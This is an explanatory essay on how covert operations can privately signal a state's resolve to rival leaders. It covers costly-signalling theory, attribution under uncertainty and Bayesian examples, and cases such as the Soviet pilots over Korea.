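# Covert Action as a Private Signal of Resolve to Rival Leaders

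## What does it mean to signal resolve in secret?

In international politics, a signal is a statement or act by which one government tries to change what another believes about it. Governments in a dispute often want to signal resolve, which is a leader's willingness to accept losses and risks to protect an interest. They usually do so openly, for example by giving a speech, sending a navy into a contested strait, or calling up army reserves. Since the 1990s, the leading theories of crisis bargaining have treated this openness as a major reason signals work, because leaders suffer consequences for breaking public promises.

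Governments can act in secret by arming rebels, bombing across a border without announcing it, or sabotaging a factory. *Covert Communication* (Carson and Yarhi-Milo, 2017) proposes that such operations can signal resolve to a rival's leaders. A signal works only if somebody sees it, but secrecy is seldom complete, and the people it shuts out are often not the people the signal is meant for. A covert operation can therefore serve as a private signal, meaning an act or message that the rival's leaders can observe but most of the public cannot.

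### Covert and clandestine action

Whether an operation can send a message depends on how much of it stays hidden. Covert action may have visible effects, but its sponsor does not acknowledge it, whereas clandestine action is meant to go unnoticed by the target. *A Matter of Trust* (Warner 2019) finds the same distinction implicit in American law. The Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 1991 defined covert action as activity to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad in which the American role is "not intended to be apparent or acknowledged publicly". This definition covers what the United States intends and admits, but leaves open what a rival's intelligence service may work out.

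Supplying rifles to a rebel army is covert, because the other side can see the rifles on the battlefield and ask where they came from. Tapping a telephone cable is clandestine, because if the tap works, the other side never notices it. Sabotage can be either. A bomb in a depot is recognizable as an attack, while a machine that wears out early because someone tampered with its parts looks like bad luck. The tampering may delay the rival just as well as the bomb, but it cannot serve as a warning if the rival doesn't know it happened.

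The same problem arises with secret capabilities. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, according to an article in War on the Rocks, but American leaders kept this quiet because they feared the Soviets would build quieter boats. While the ability stayed secret, it could not deter Soviet leaders. After a spy ring revealed it, the United States took years to regain even part of what it had lost. *Conceal or Reveal?*, an article in the journal *International Security*, describes a standing trade-off between the political gain from showing a secret capability and the military gain from hiding it. It argues that states are more willing to reveal a capability when they could duplicate it.

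Hänni points out in *Intelligence and strategic communication* that covert action is rarely completely secret, and that governments can exploit the part that shows. The intended audience varies. When the KGB, the Soviet security service, killed intelligence officers who had defected, it mainly wanted to frighten its own staff out of defecting. Other operations are aimed at the general public, allies or rivals. The argument about resolve mostly concerns signals to the leaders of a rival state.

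### Why a leader's word is not enough

Carson and Yarhi-Milo define resolve "as determination to stand firm to protect one's interest" (quoted in O'Rourke 2017, *Article Review 76*). Resolve can be narrow or broad. A government may want to show only that it will defend its position in one country, or it may want its rival to expect the same firmness in every future crisis.

A rival cannot learn how resolved a leader is just by asking. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives the standard explanation. Two states heading for a costly war would nearly always both do better with some negotiated settlement. One reason they may fail to find it is that each has private information about its own strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Similarly, a buyer who says "that is my final offer" may be telling the truth, but a buyer willing to pay more would say the same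 thing.

The economist Thomas Schelling, whose work in the 1950s and 1960s brought game theory into the study of foreign policy, observed in *The Art of Commitment* that persuading others that a state would fight abroad at great cost takes both military capability and "projecting intentions".

The usual solution is a costly signal, an act that is informative because an unresolved leader would be less willing to bear its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that a resolved leader values a disputed island at 10, an unresolved leader values it at 3, and the rival will give way if convinced that it faces the resolved one. A statement costs nothing, so both kinds of leader would make it and the rival would learn nothing. A mobilization that costs 5 is worthwhile only for the resolved leader, so a rival who sees the troops can infer which kind of leader it faces. This inference requires a cost between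 3 and 10, because an unresolved leader would also mobilize at a lower cost and even a resolved leader would not at a higher one.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides costly signals into two kinds. A leader can sink costs by spending something now that nobody can recover. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) gives the example of a US nuclear base built in a country the United States wants to defend. The construction money is gone whether or not anyone attacks. A leader can also tie hands by arranging to suffer later for backing down. A president who publicly vows to defend an ally spends nothing that day, but stands to lose votes by abandoning the ally if it is attacked.

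Sunk costs reveal how much a leader already cared, but in Fearon's definition they "do not affect the relative value of fighting versus acquiescing" once a challenge arrives. Tied hands change what the leader will prefer to do, because they make retreat more damaging. Real cases tend to mix the two, as Fearon acknowledged. His example was President Clinton's mobilization against Haiti, which was so large and visible that calling it off would have been politically embarrassing. Slantchev, another theorist of crisis bargaining, argues that mobilizing troops both costs money and commits the leader who does it.

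### Audience costs and the case against secrecy

An audience cost is what a leader loses at home by backing down from a public commitment. The term comes from Fearon (1994), *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*. In Fearon's model, two leaders face each other in a public crisis, and each decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer the crisis lasts, the more a leader loses at home by backing down. A leader who would never fight therefore has reason to back down early, and one who stays in shows a willingness to go to war. The model also implies that democracies should signal more clearly than autocracies, because democratic leaders answer to stronger domestic audiences.

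Secrecy can seem to strip a signal of its force, because people at home cannot punish a leader for dropping a threat they never knew about. *Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) summarizes the conventional models as holding that leaders must go public because they cannot tie their hands in private. In Fearon's 1997 analysis, leaders did better on average by tying hands than by sinking costs, even though tying hands raised the risk of war, so losing that option looked serious. *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals* (Katagiri and Min 2018) derives a ranking from the standard logic, in which private statements are the least credible, actions are more credible, and public statements are at least as credible as actions.

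The ranking of public threats above private ones has not held up well. In Kurizaki's own model, private threats are less credible but can compel just as effectively, because the target can give in without being humiliated at home. Katagiri and Min tested the ranking on more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin Crisis of 1958 to 1963, comparing what the Soviet and East German governments did, said publicly and said privately with how the White House judged Soviet resolve. Actions affected American judgements most. Statements had little effect by comparison, though private ones had more than public ones. *Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* (2024), a survey experiment with 1,203 American citizens, found that both kinds of threat made a country seem likelier to stand firm, and that public threats did so slightly more. The Berlin documents are the better guide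 to how leaders read each other, since they record officials' judgements in a real crisis, but they cover only one crisis and one government's reading of it.

Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, goes further and argues that leaders mostly avoid tying their hands. They fear being dragged into the wrong war and prefer to sink costs, which adds credibility but still lets them back down. If Reiter is right, a leader who acts in secret gives up an option that leaders seldom use anyway.

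Kurizaki's model, the Berlin comparison and the survey all deal with private words, so they don't show that covert action, which is a private deed, can signal resolve. The old ranking doesn't include private deeds. A leader who secretly ships weapons to a rebel army creates few audience costs, but still pays for the weapons and risks retaliation. In Fearon's terms, secrecy removes most of the hand-tying but leaves the sunk costs in place.

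### Coercion and brute force

Showing resolve is only part of getting a rival to change course. Schelling's *The Diplomacy of Violence* (1966) distinguishes brute force from coercion, describing the difference as that between "taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Brute force takes or destroys something directly, whatever the other side chooses, while coercion changes the other side's choices by threatening harm that it can still avoid. Brute force succeeds when a state uses it, but the power to hurt works best in reserve, because the victim complies when it expects more harm.

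Besides a frightening act, coercion therefore needs a demand, so that the target knows what behaviour will bring on the harm and what will stop it; a threat of further harm; and an assurance that compliance will end the harm. People forget the assurance most easily, perhaps because it sounds out of place next to violence. Schelling argued that a victim who expects to suffer either way has no reason to give in, because the prospect of certain death "may stun him, but it gives him no choice".

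The damage from an attack doesn't always show whether it was coercion or brute force. Schelling's example was the German offensive at Verdun in 1916. The same deaths were brute force if the aim was to use up French soldiers as a military asset, but coercion if it was to make the loss of so many sons and husbands unbearable, so that France would surrender. In an open campaign, the attacker can explain what it wants. A covert operation usually comes without an explanation, so the target has to work out from the damage, and from whatever it hears through other channels, whether there is a demand behind it and whether meeting the demand would help.

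A signal of resolve mainly supports the threat, because it can persuade a rival that more will follow. The demand and the assurance have to reach the rival some other way, unless they are obvious from the situation.

### Four steps from the act to the belief

Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue that covert action can credibly communicate resolve, though most earlier research regarded it as, in their words, "uniquely uninformative". They hold that rivals and local allies both tend to observe covert action and can understand its message. In their view, the message is believable because starting or expanding an operation requires spending money and risks retaliation and trouble at home. They base the claim on Soviet and American interventions in Angola and Afghanistan.

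Their argument depends on the rival's leaders noticing and understanding the signal, as well as believing it. Models of costly signals tend to cover only whether the other side believes a signal it has already seen and understood. A government that signals in secret cannot take those earlier stages for granted. Suppose it wants a neighbour to stop arming an insurgency, and its agents blow up one of the neighbour's arms depots. The warning has to get through four steps to work.

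1. The neighbour's leaders must notice the act. Depots explode by accident, and a blast that passes for one sends no message.
2. They must attribute it. Attribution is the target's judgement of who carried out an operation and on whose orders. If they blame a local gang, they learn nothing about the foreign government's resolve.
3. They must understand it as a message. This is intelligibility: whether the target sees that a message was meant and what it says. The leaders may know exactly who planted the bomb and still conclude that the attacker simply wanted the weapons gone.
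4. They must believe it. This is credibility, and it is where costly signals come in. The leaders may grasp the warning perfectly well and decide that a government which would not put its name to one bomb is unlikely to risk a war.

If the warning had an 80 percent chance of passing each of the four steps, given that it had passed the earlier ones, it would pass all four only about 41 percent of the time.

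A public signal is easier to attribute, but it can fail at other steps. Leaders miss some signals. Katagiri and Min count over 10,700 Soviet items on Berlin from 1958 to 1963 in the files of the American service that monitored foreign broadcasts and press statements, far more than any president could weigh. Leaders also misread signals they notice. In October 1973, during the Yom Kippur War, the Nixon administration put American forces worldwide on high alert to show resolve to Moscow. The Soviet leaders knew about the alert and who had ordered it, but many of them concluded that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from Watergate.

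## Will the rival's leaders know who acted, and that a message was meant?

Governments seldom hide a covert operation from those with the most reason to look for it. *Secret Wars* (Carson 2018) examines covert interventions in foreign wars from the First World War to the American occupation of Iraq, and finds that other major powers almost always detected them. The true detection rate is probably somewhat lower, because an operation that nobody noticed may leave nothing in the archives. Major powers also have large intelligence services, and sending men and equipment into a war leaves many traces, so a single act of sabotage against a country with a small intelligence service has a better chance of staying hidden.

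Carson and Yarhi-Milo have two audiences in mind, local allies and strategic adversaries. Local allies see an operation because they take part in it. A rebel commander knows who is delivering the rifles, and can judge from the size of the deliveries how much the sponsor cares. Strategic adversaries see the operation because they often have troops, clients or agents in the same place. Ordinary citizens don't have this access, and mostly depend on what governments admit and journalists uncover.

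### The backstage

Carson and Yarhi-Milo use the term "backstage" for the space these insiders can see, borrowing it from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. Goffman's performers keep up an appearance in front of the audience and do things backstage that would spoil it (Winter-Levy, *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, 2019). Carson applies the comparison to limited war, with the domestic public as the audience and the rival governments as the performers. In an interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*, 2019), he describes the adversary as "a co-star in the performance of limited war", with access to the backstage.

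Rival leaders who can see a covert act must still interpret it. Carson and Yarhi-Milo hold that states share "a basic communicative grammar regarding activity in the covert realm" (quoted in O'Rourke). As part of this grammar, calling soldiers "volunteers" marks an intervention as unofficial even when nobody is fooled. In *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, Goddard (2020) highlights reviewer Dan Reiter's objection that Carson's book relies on such conventions without explaining why they exist. Without that explanation, it is hard to know how widely the argument applies. The superpowers had decades to learn each other's habits, and two governments with less shared experience may not attach the same meaning to the same act.

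### Degrees of deniability

American doctrine long treated secrecy as all or nothing. A 1948 National Security Council directive defined covert operations as ones in which American responsibility "is not evident to unauthorized persons" and which the government could plausibly disclaim if uncovered. Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue in *Grey is the new black* that this conflates how visible the sponsor is with whether it admits its role. Many of the best-known covert operations were visible but unacknowledged, a condition they call implausible deniability. American newspapers wrote about the CIA's training of Cuban exiles before the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, and some of the Cold War's "secret armies" had as many as 40,000 people.

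In 1964, while Britain was fighting undeclared wars against Egyptian interests in Yemen and against Indonesia, a British government committee separated "untraceable" operations from "deniable" ones. In an untraceable operation, British involvement "at best will not even be suspected and at worst cannot be proved". In a deniable one, people would probably suspect Britain and might have decent evidence, but ministers could still deny involvement in Parliament or at the United Nations. President Nasser of Egypt knew about the Yemen operation and even sent the men running it a Christmas card.

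For a government that wants to warn a rival, a deniable operation in this British sense is more useful than an untraceable one. The rival's leaders can work out who is responsible, but because no one has admitted it, everyone still has room to avoid a public confrontation.

Phones and satellites are making that middle ground harder to maintain. de Buchet (2025), in *Crisis of Secrecy*, points to smartphone photographs that proved Russian troops were in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Private researchers can now find evidence that only intelligence services once had. Winter-Levy cites Bellingcat, a group that apparently identified the Russian agents who went to Britain to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain. Better public evidence helps a rival's leaders work out who acted, but it also informs the public, so the signal is no longer private. Such evidence does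 not always settle the matter for the public, since Cormac and Aldrich note that western news outlets kept respectfully reporting Moscow's denials over Ukraine despite ample evidence against them.

### Soviet pilots in Korea

The air war over Korea is the clearest case of a secret that a rival's leaders knew and their public did not. On 1 November 1950, Russian pilots in swept-wing jets attacked United Nations aircraft over the Yalu River, on the border between China and North Korea, according to a history of the air war by Xiaoming Zhang that The Washington Times (2003) reviewed. During the war, the Soviet Union sent an estimated 40,000 to 70,000 personnel to fly fighters and operate air defences, John Schuessler writes in Goddard's roundtable. They fought in every major air battle until spring 1953, and Soviet records credit them with shooting down 1,097 aircraft.

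In memos from late 1951 and early 1952, during the Korean War, which Winter-Levy quotes, American intelligence agencies concluded that a "de facto air war" was under way between the United Nations and the Soviet Union. The CIA reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were physically involved, with pilots flying more than 150 aircraft on daily combat missions.

American leaders did not reveal that Soviet airmen were shooting down Americans in Korea. Carson argues that they feared an announcement would bring demands to retaliate against the Soviet Union, which might turn a war confined to Korea into a world war. Moscow had the same reason to keep quiet. Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) calls this "tacit collusion", meaning that each side keeps the other's secret without any agreement to do so. Carson told E-International Relations that such silence also shows that a government wants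 to preserve a war's limits, whereas exposing a rival's breach of those limits suggests that it does not much care about them.

The public learned who the pilots were only about four decades later. The US Air Force's official history, published in 1983, still suggested that they were Chinese. American airmen had called the best enemy pilots "honchos" without being sure where they came from. Soviet veterans began to speak openly only in 1989, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*.

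The Korean War is strong evidence that leaders can know who acted long before the public does, but weaker evidence that Moscow was sending a message. American aircraft had dominated the sky until the Soviet pilots arrived, so the pilots would have been militarily useful even if Washington had never identified them. American officials could infer from their presence that Stalin would risk Soviet lives over Korea, but the memos on what Washington knew cannot show whether he meant them to infer it.

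### Attribution as a matter of degree

American analysts had few candidates to consider over Korea, but after an unexplained explosion there may be many, and the target's leaders have to judge how likely each one is. They weigh physical evidence, such as the type of explosive, and also reason from the result. The 2024 draft of *Cover Stories*, a working paper on covert action, argues that audiences infer whether a state authorised an operation partly from the outcomes they observe.

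Identifying the country responsible may not be enough either, because the rival also needs to judge its leader's resolve. Cormac and Aldrich observe that deniability often protects a president or prime minister, who can disown an operation as the work of "rogue elephants" in the intelligence services. If the rival believes this story, it learns very little about how far that leader would go.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models mathematically how a defender assigns blame when it can't be sure who attacked, or whether anyone did. The defender faces several potential attackers, at most one of which gets an opportunity to attack. It then sees a clue and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. It can make three kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, it perceives an attack that never happened. In a detection failure, it misses a real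 one, as Iran did when it attributed the damage from the Stuxnet computer worm to causes such as faulty parts. In a misidentification, it blames the wrong attacker.

The defender combines the clue with what it already believes about each suspect. If there are no false alarms and every suspect is equally likely to get an opportunity, the model's formula for guilt reduces to:

probability that suspect 1 did it = *p₁c₁* / (*p₁c₁* + *p₂c₂* + … + *pₙcₙ*)

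Here *p* is the chance that a suspect attacks when it has the opportunity, and *c* is the chance that its attack would leave this clue. A suspect therefore attracts blame both for fitting the evidence and for being likely to attack when it can.

When one suspect becomes more aggressive, the defender blames it more for any given attack and blames the others less, because the suspects' probabilities of guilt must add up to one. The others then have less retaliation to fear, so they attack more often as well. Baliga and colleagues describe them as hiding behind the aggressive one. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence did this deliberately in 2018, when it routed a cyberattack on the Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

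In the model, noticing more attacks can also leave a defender worse off. In an example with invented numbers, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the suspects. Israel attacks on 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia on 50 percent. Two thirds of Israeli attacks leave a clue that points to Israel, and Iran misses the rest. Iran misses a third of Saudi attacks, another third look Israeli, and the remaining third are unmistakably Saudi. When Iran sees an Israeli-looking clue, the chance that Israel is guilty is 16 in 21 under the formula, or about 76 percent. Iran retaliates because this is above the 75 percent threshold it requires.

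Suppose Iran's detection improves until it notices every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss look Saudi. A Saudi-looking clue is then weak evidence of Saudi guilt, so Iran stops retaliating after seeing one. Saudi Arabia no longer faces retaliation and attacks whenever it can. This makes it more likely that an Israeli-looking clue comes from a Saudi attack, and Iran's confidence in Israel's guilt falls to about 62 percent. Iran therefore stops retaliating against Israel too, and Israel also attacks whenever it can. Better detection does strengthen deterrence in the model when Iran can correctly identify who carried out the attacks it newly notices.

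The attackers in this model want to escape blame, but a government sending a warning wants the rival's leaders to blame it. The way rivals judge who is responsible can work against such a government. If a state almost never uses sabotage, rivals may blame its one warning on a neighbour that uses sabotage all the time. A notorious state has the opposite problem, because rivals also blame it for accidents and other people's work. Cormac and Aldrich describe western commentators who saw Russian subversion "behind every gooseberry bush". That reputation may suit the Kremlin, but it makes any particular Russian warning harder to pick out.

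A covert act can signal resolve even if the rival's leaders are unsure who carried it out. Suppose they think there is a 30 percent chance that a government is resolved. They would raise this to 70 percent if they were certain it had bombed their depot, and leave it at 30 percent if they were certain it had not. If they are 60 percent sure it did, their estimate rises to 54 percent (0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30). Leaders may reasonably wait until they are nearly certain before retaliating, because they have to choose whom to hit, but they can revise their opinion of a rival with much less certainty.

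The knowledge must also reach the people who make decisions. British special forces raided Indonesian positions in the mid-1960s partly to deter further attacks. Cormac and Aldrich report that the raids did not have the intended effect because communication within the Indonesian army was so poor.

### From an act to a message

Leaders who know who carried out a covert action may still see no message in it. In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. A signal is a deliberate message, such as a diplomatic note, whose meaning depends on an understanding between sender and receiver. An index is behaviour that observers treat as evidence because they think it reflects the actor's real abilities or intentions, whether or not the actor meant to reveal them. A card player who announces a strong hand is sending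 a signal, while trembling fingers are an index. Jervis also noted that people can fake an index once they know that others are watching for it.

Covert operations often work as indices. If a rival's spies discover a shipload of missiles on its way to a rebel army, the rival's leaders learn that the sponsor cares enough to pay for missiles and risk being caught. They learn this even if the sponsor hoped they would never find out. They may trust the discovery more because nobody seems to have staged it for them.

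Rival leaders can therefore learn of a sponsor's resolve without recognising a message, which makes Carson and Yarhi-Milo's argument easier to accept. But an index carries no demand, so leaders who find the missiles know that the sponsor is serious about the war but not what would satisfy it. This may be enough for a government that only wants a reputation for firmness, but not for one trying to coerce its rival.

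The sender may also have meant the message for someone other than the rival. Hänni, writing for Centrum Balticum, divides signalling through covert action into three forms. Internal signalling is aimed at the sender's own intelligence services or political leaders, as with the KGB's killing of defectors. Peer signalling is aimed at allies or rivals. In 1978 Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, poisoned Wadi Haddad, who planned attacks for a Palestinian militant group. He died slowly in an East Berlin hospital. Mossad's counterterrorism chief said that such stories reach other terrorists and "get into their minds, cause them awe and terror". Public signalling is aimed at a wider population. Hänni says this "arguably" includes the poisonings of Skripal and of Alexander Litvinenko, a defector from the Russian security service.

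One operation can have several audiences. When Mossad killed Herberts Cukurs, a Latvian who had helped the Nazis murder the Jews of Riga, it left papers about his crimes and a verdict signed "Those Who Will Never Forget" with his body. Hänni reads this as a message to Holocaust survivors, the world, and Nazi criminals still in hiding. When there are several possible audiences, a rival government has a harder time working out what an operation means. British leaders could take the attack on Skripal as a challenge to Britain, or as a warning to Russian officers that happened to take place in Britain. If they took it as a warning to Russian officers, they would learn less about what Russia would risk in a dispute with Britain.

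### How could a target tell?

O'Rourke asks how a target would know that a covert intervention was a signal. Governments also act covertly to gain surprise, to save money and soldiers, and to hide that they are breaking rules they publicly defend. A government that finds foreign weapons in rebel hands could explain them by any of these motives, without inferring a message. O'Rourke adds that Carson and Yarhi-Milo's cases can seem circular, because the main message they find is that the state was willing to intervene covertly, which the intervention itself already showed.

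Jervis's distinction partly answers this objection. A rival who doubted a government's willingness to intervene can learn of it from an index. But the objection still applies fully when the government wants to convey anything more. If it wants its secret bombing to mean "stop arming the rebels" or "we will send troops next", something besides the bombing has to convey that meaning.

Precedent can help leaders interpret a covert act. Leaders who have watched a rival for years know what is normal for it and notice when it does something new. What they consider normal depends on who leads the rival state as well as on the state itself. Carson told E-International Relations that an increase in covert aid to Saudi operations in Yemen would have had few plausible meanings under George W. Bush or Barack Obama, but could have had many under Donald Trump, who was much less predictable.

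Timing and choice of target help too. If the neighbour that is arming an insurgency refuses a demand to stop, and its arms depot explodes two nights later, its leaders would very likely see the connection. If an ordinary fuel store blew up six months later, they might never see it. In 2007 Israel bombed a suspected nuclear reactor in Syria without admitting it. Cormac and Aldrich, drawing on Carson and Yarhi-Milo, treat the strike as a display of resolve to other governments seeking nuclear weapons, above all Iran, and argue that it could deter them only if Israel's denials were implausible. The choice of target made clear what any warning was about, but destroying the reactor was also reason enough for Israel to attack without intending a warning.

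The surest way to help the rival's leaders understand a covert act is to send a private message that matches it. An envoy or an intelligence channel can tell them who was responsible, what they should stop doing and what will happen if they do, without a public admission. But the rival can publish the message or use it as proof. Some governments settle for hints. In 1980 Lord Carrington, the British foreign secretary, refused to deny that Britain was arming the Afghan resistance, partly because a denial would "remove an incentive on the Soviet Union to look for a political solution". Cormac and Aldrich point out that Britain was therefore unofficially hinting at more covert action than it was carrying out. A rival who knows that governments hint at more than they are doing will treat hints with some caution.

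A recognisable limit can also mark an operation as a message. In Korea, the Soviet Union confined its secret role to the air war and air defence, and left the ground fighting to others. A limit this simple suggests that someone is deciding how far to go and could go further, although the rival may put it down to timidity. It also makes brute force a less likely explanation, because saboteurs who only wanted to destroy the neighbour's weapons would have little reason to blow up one depot and leave four equally exposed ones standing.

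## Why would they believe the message?

Once a rival's leaders know who is behind an operation, they still have to judge how far that government would go. Carson and Yarhi-Milo identify three reasons a covert operation is unattractive as a bluff. The sponsor spends resources it cannot get back (sunk costs), it risks the target escalating in response (counter-escalation risk), and its leader risks trouble at home (domestic political risk).

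### Sunk costs

The sponsor of a covert operation loses money, weapons and sometimes lives. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, quoted by O'Rourke, write that covert action often carries "significant expenditures of non-recoverable resources", which sets the governments that use it apart from more cautious ones. For example, a sponsor does not get back the rifles it sends to a rebel army. An unresolved leader could buy the same rifles, but would gain less from the expense, because that leader cares less whether the rebels survive.

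Local allies can count the deliveries, but a rival sees only the weapons its troops capture and has to estimate the rest.

In Quek's controlled experiments on costly signals, a low sunk cost made a signal no more credible than a free one, while a high sunk cost made it much more credible. If leaders judge costs as Quek's participants did, a few crates of old rifles would show very little by their price alone. O'Rourke points out that covert operations are usually cheap compared with open war.

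Much of the cost of a secret war comes later, because rebels need ammunition every month. Quek calls such future payments installment costs and distinguishes them from sunk costs. In the example of American nuclear weapons abroad, fitting out existing airbases to hold the weapons cost $384 million in total. Quek estimates that maintaining a single base with 20 warheads costs about $260 million a year.

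A rival who discovers a new supply line knows the sponsor has already spent money on it, but has to guess how long it will stay open, since the sponsor may be able to close it at any time. Quek suggests that a government in this position may need some other way to tie its hands. Secrecy makes that difficult, because few people at home would notice if the leader ended the programme.

In Quek's experiments, one kind of cost, which Quek calls reducible, did improve credibility even when it was low. The sender pays a reducible cost now but can offset it later by carrying out the threat. A hidden airstrip stocked with fuel near a disputed border might work this way, because the sponsor benefits from the spending only if it sends the planes.

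### The risk that the target hits back

The target of a covert operation may bomb the rebels' supply base, arm the sponsor's enemies or send in its army. Carson and Yarhi-Milo argue, in another passage O'Rourke quotes, that covert action can look credible "because of its impact on the risk of crisis escalation". A leader who is unwilling to fight has the most to fear from retaliation, because it forces a choice between an unwanted war and a humiliating retreat.

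The rival can judge the risk of retaliation well because it decides whether to retaliate. It can only guess at the sponsor's budget, but it knows how close it came to striking back. However, only the risk the sponsor thought it was taking reveals its resolve. If the sponsor badly underestimated the rival's anger, it thought it was taking a smaller risk than the rival supposes.

Rivals' habit of keeping each other's secrets reduces the risk further. Carson told E-International Relations that such collusion probably creates "something of a moral hazard", because a government that feels safe from exposure may be more willing to intervene. This lower risk means that governments that care less can send the same signal. Carson adds that a rival can still punish them in other ways, for instance by retaliating covertly.

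A denial may lower the risk further, even when nobody believes it. *Denying the Obvious* compares public reactions to openly acknowledged attacks with reactions to attacks that are covert in name only, and finds that denials significantly reduce the pressure to escalate. An earlier study by Pischedda and Cheon found no such effect. That disagreement is one reason for caution. Another is the focus on public opinion, since leaders who have just lost a depot may want revenge whatever their citizens think. But if denials do calm the public, a sponsor that denies an attack risks less than one that admits it.

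### The risk at home

A leader whose secret operation becomes public may face hearings, lose votes or lose funding for the operation. *Covert Action Reconsidered*, an article in the CIA's journal, describes secrecy as difficult to maintain and "embarrassing or even fatal to lose". Carson and Yarhi-Milo, quoted by O'Rourke, argue that a leader who acts despite strong domestic opposition looks "more hawkish and risk-acceptant than domestic political rivals". A leader who cared little about the dispute would have no reason to risk a scandal over it.

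Unlike an audience cost, the risk of exposure gives a leader little reason to stand firm. A leader whose secret war is exposed may be punished for having started it at all, and standing firm doesn't undo that. Taking the risk shows what the leader was willing to gamble at the start, but gives little assurance that the leader will carry on.

The rival can also expose the operation. Once its intelligence service has good evidence, its leaders can give it to a newspaper. A leader who acts where the rival is sure to notice therefore gives the rival the means to start a scandal.

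Foreign leaders can't easily tell how large this gamble is. The February 2026 draft of *Cover Stories* argues that governments use public actions to give a misleading explanation for what they do in secret. A rival who doesn't know how good the cover story is may overestimate how much the leader is risking.

Expanding a covert operation such as an airlift tends to make it more expensive, more provocative to the target and harder to hide from journalists. This helps explain why Carson and Yarhi-Milo look for evidence of resolve in decisions to expand covert action as well as to begin it.

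### When would only a resolved leader act?

A simple model shows how these costs can separate resolved leaders from unresolved ones. Suppose a government is deciding whether to secretly arm a rebel army. The operation costs *c* in money and weapons, and with probability *p* it also leads to a loss *L* through retaliation or a scandal at home. The expected cost is therefore *c* + *pL*.

Success means that the rebels survive. This is worth *Vᵣ* to a resolved leader and a smaller amount, *Vᵤ*, to an unresolved one. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the operation is sure to save the rebels, whatever else happens. A resolved leader acts if *Vᵣ* is greater than *c* + *pL*, and an unresolved leader holds back if *Vᵤ* is less than *c* + *pL*. Only the resolved leader acts when both are true:

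*Vᵤ* < *c* + *pL* < *Vᵣ*

Suppose the rebels' survival is worth 10 to a resolved leader and 3 to an unresolved one. The weapons cost 1, and there is a 20 percent chance of a loss of 20. The expected cost is 1 + (0.2 × 20) = 5, so only the resolved leader acts. Both leaders would pay 1 for the weapons if there were no risk, so the risk is mainly what separates them. The same is probably true of many covert operations, which are cheap to run but dangerous if they go wrong.

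If the rival always keeps quiet and rarely retaliates, the chance of the loss might fall to 5 percent. The expected cost is then 2, so both leaders act and the rival learns nothing about which one it faces. If the chance rises to 50 percent, the expected cost is 11 and neither acts. With these numbers, the operation lets the rival tell the two leaders apart only when the chance of the loss is between 10 and 45 percent.

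The model leaves out the temptation to bluff. If a reputation for resolve is worth another 3 to either leader, an unresolved leader gains 6 from an operation that convinces the rival, so an expected cost of 5 no longer prevents the bluff and the cost would have to be above 6. But an unresolved leader probably suffers more from retaliation, having no wish to fight back, and this larger *L* makes resolved and unresolved leaders easier to tell apart.

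### How far should the rival change its mind?

Real leaders do not sort themselves this neatly. A rival doesn't know exactly what an operation cost or how risky it looked to the sponsor, and some unresolved leaders are reckless. The rival can still use Bayes' rule, the correct way to revise a probability given new evidence.

Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30 percent chance that it faces a resolved leader. It also believes that resolved leaders would launch this operation 80 percent of the time and unresolved ones 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 leaders in this position, 30 would be resolved and 24 of those would act. The other 70 would be unresolved and 14 of those would act. Of the 38 leaders who act, 24 are resolved, so a rival who sees the operation should raise its estimate to about 63 percent:

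(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 63 percent

Now suppose the operation is useful in itself. Perhaps the rebels will hand over a captured radar that any government would like to examine, so 60 percent of unresolved leaders would act too. Resolved leaders still act 80 percent of the time. The rival's estimate now rises only from 30 to about 36 percent:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.24 / 0.66 ≈ 36 percent

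The resolved leaders are the same in both examples. The evidence is weaker because so many unresolved leaders would have done the same thing. An operation that unresolved leaders would also find worthwhile is therefore weak evidence of resolve, even if it is expensive and dangerous. A rival interpreting a covert operation should ask what a government that cared much less would have done in the same position.

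This problem affects many operations that might serve as signals, including the Soviet air war in Korea and Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor. Such acts could still be informative if a less determined government would have found the risk too high, but their military value makes it harder to judge whether it would have.

Repeated decisions can add up to stronger evidence. In the first example, a resolved leader is four times as likely to act as an unresolved one. If the leader then expands the operation, and that decision is equally telling, the rival's estimate of the chance that the leader is resolved rises from 63 to about 87 percent. In the second example, two such decisions raise it to only about 43 percent. These figures generously assume that each decision provides independent evidence, but a leader who has already started a secret war may expand it just to avoid admitting that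 the first shipment was wasted.

Useful operations can also make a threat more credible by improving the sender's chances in a war. Slantchev models military moves that do this as well as sending a signal. They work much like audience costs, but do not depend on whether the sender is a democracy. If a secret airlift turns a beaten rebel force into one that can hold a capital, the sponsor has a better chance of winning and therefore less reason to back down. The rival should then expect it to be firmer, even if the airlift revealed little or nothing about how much the sponsor cared beforehand.

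### Did American presidents pay a price at home?

The domestic part of the argument requires secret operations to be politically risky for the leaders who order them. Many scholars of American foreign policy have assumed the reverse, that a president who faces a hostile Congress can turn to the CIA instead of the army because secrecy keeps legislators from knowing enough to object.

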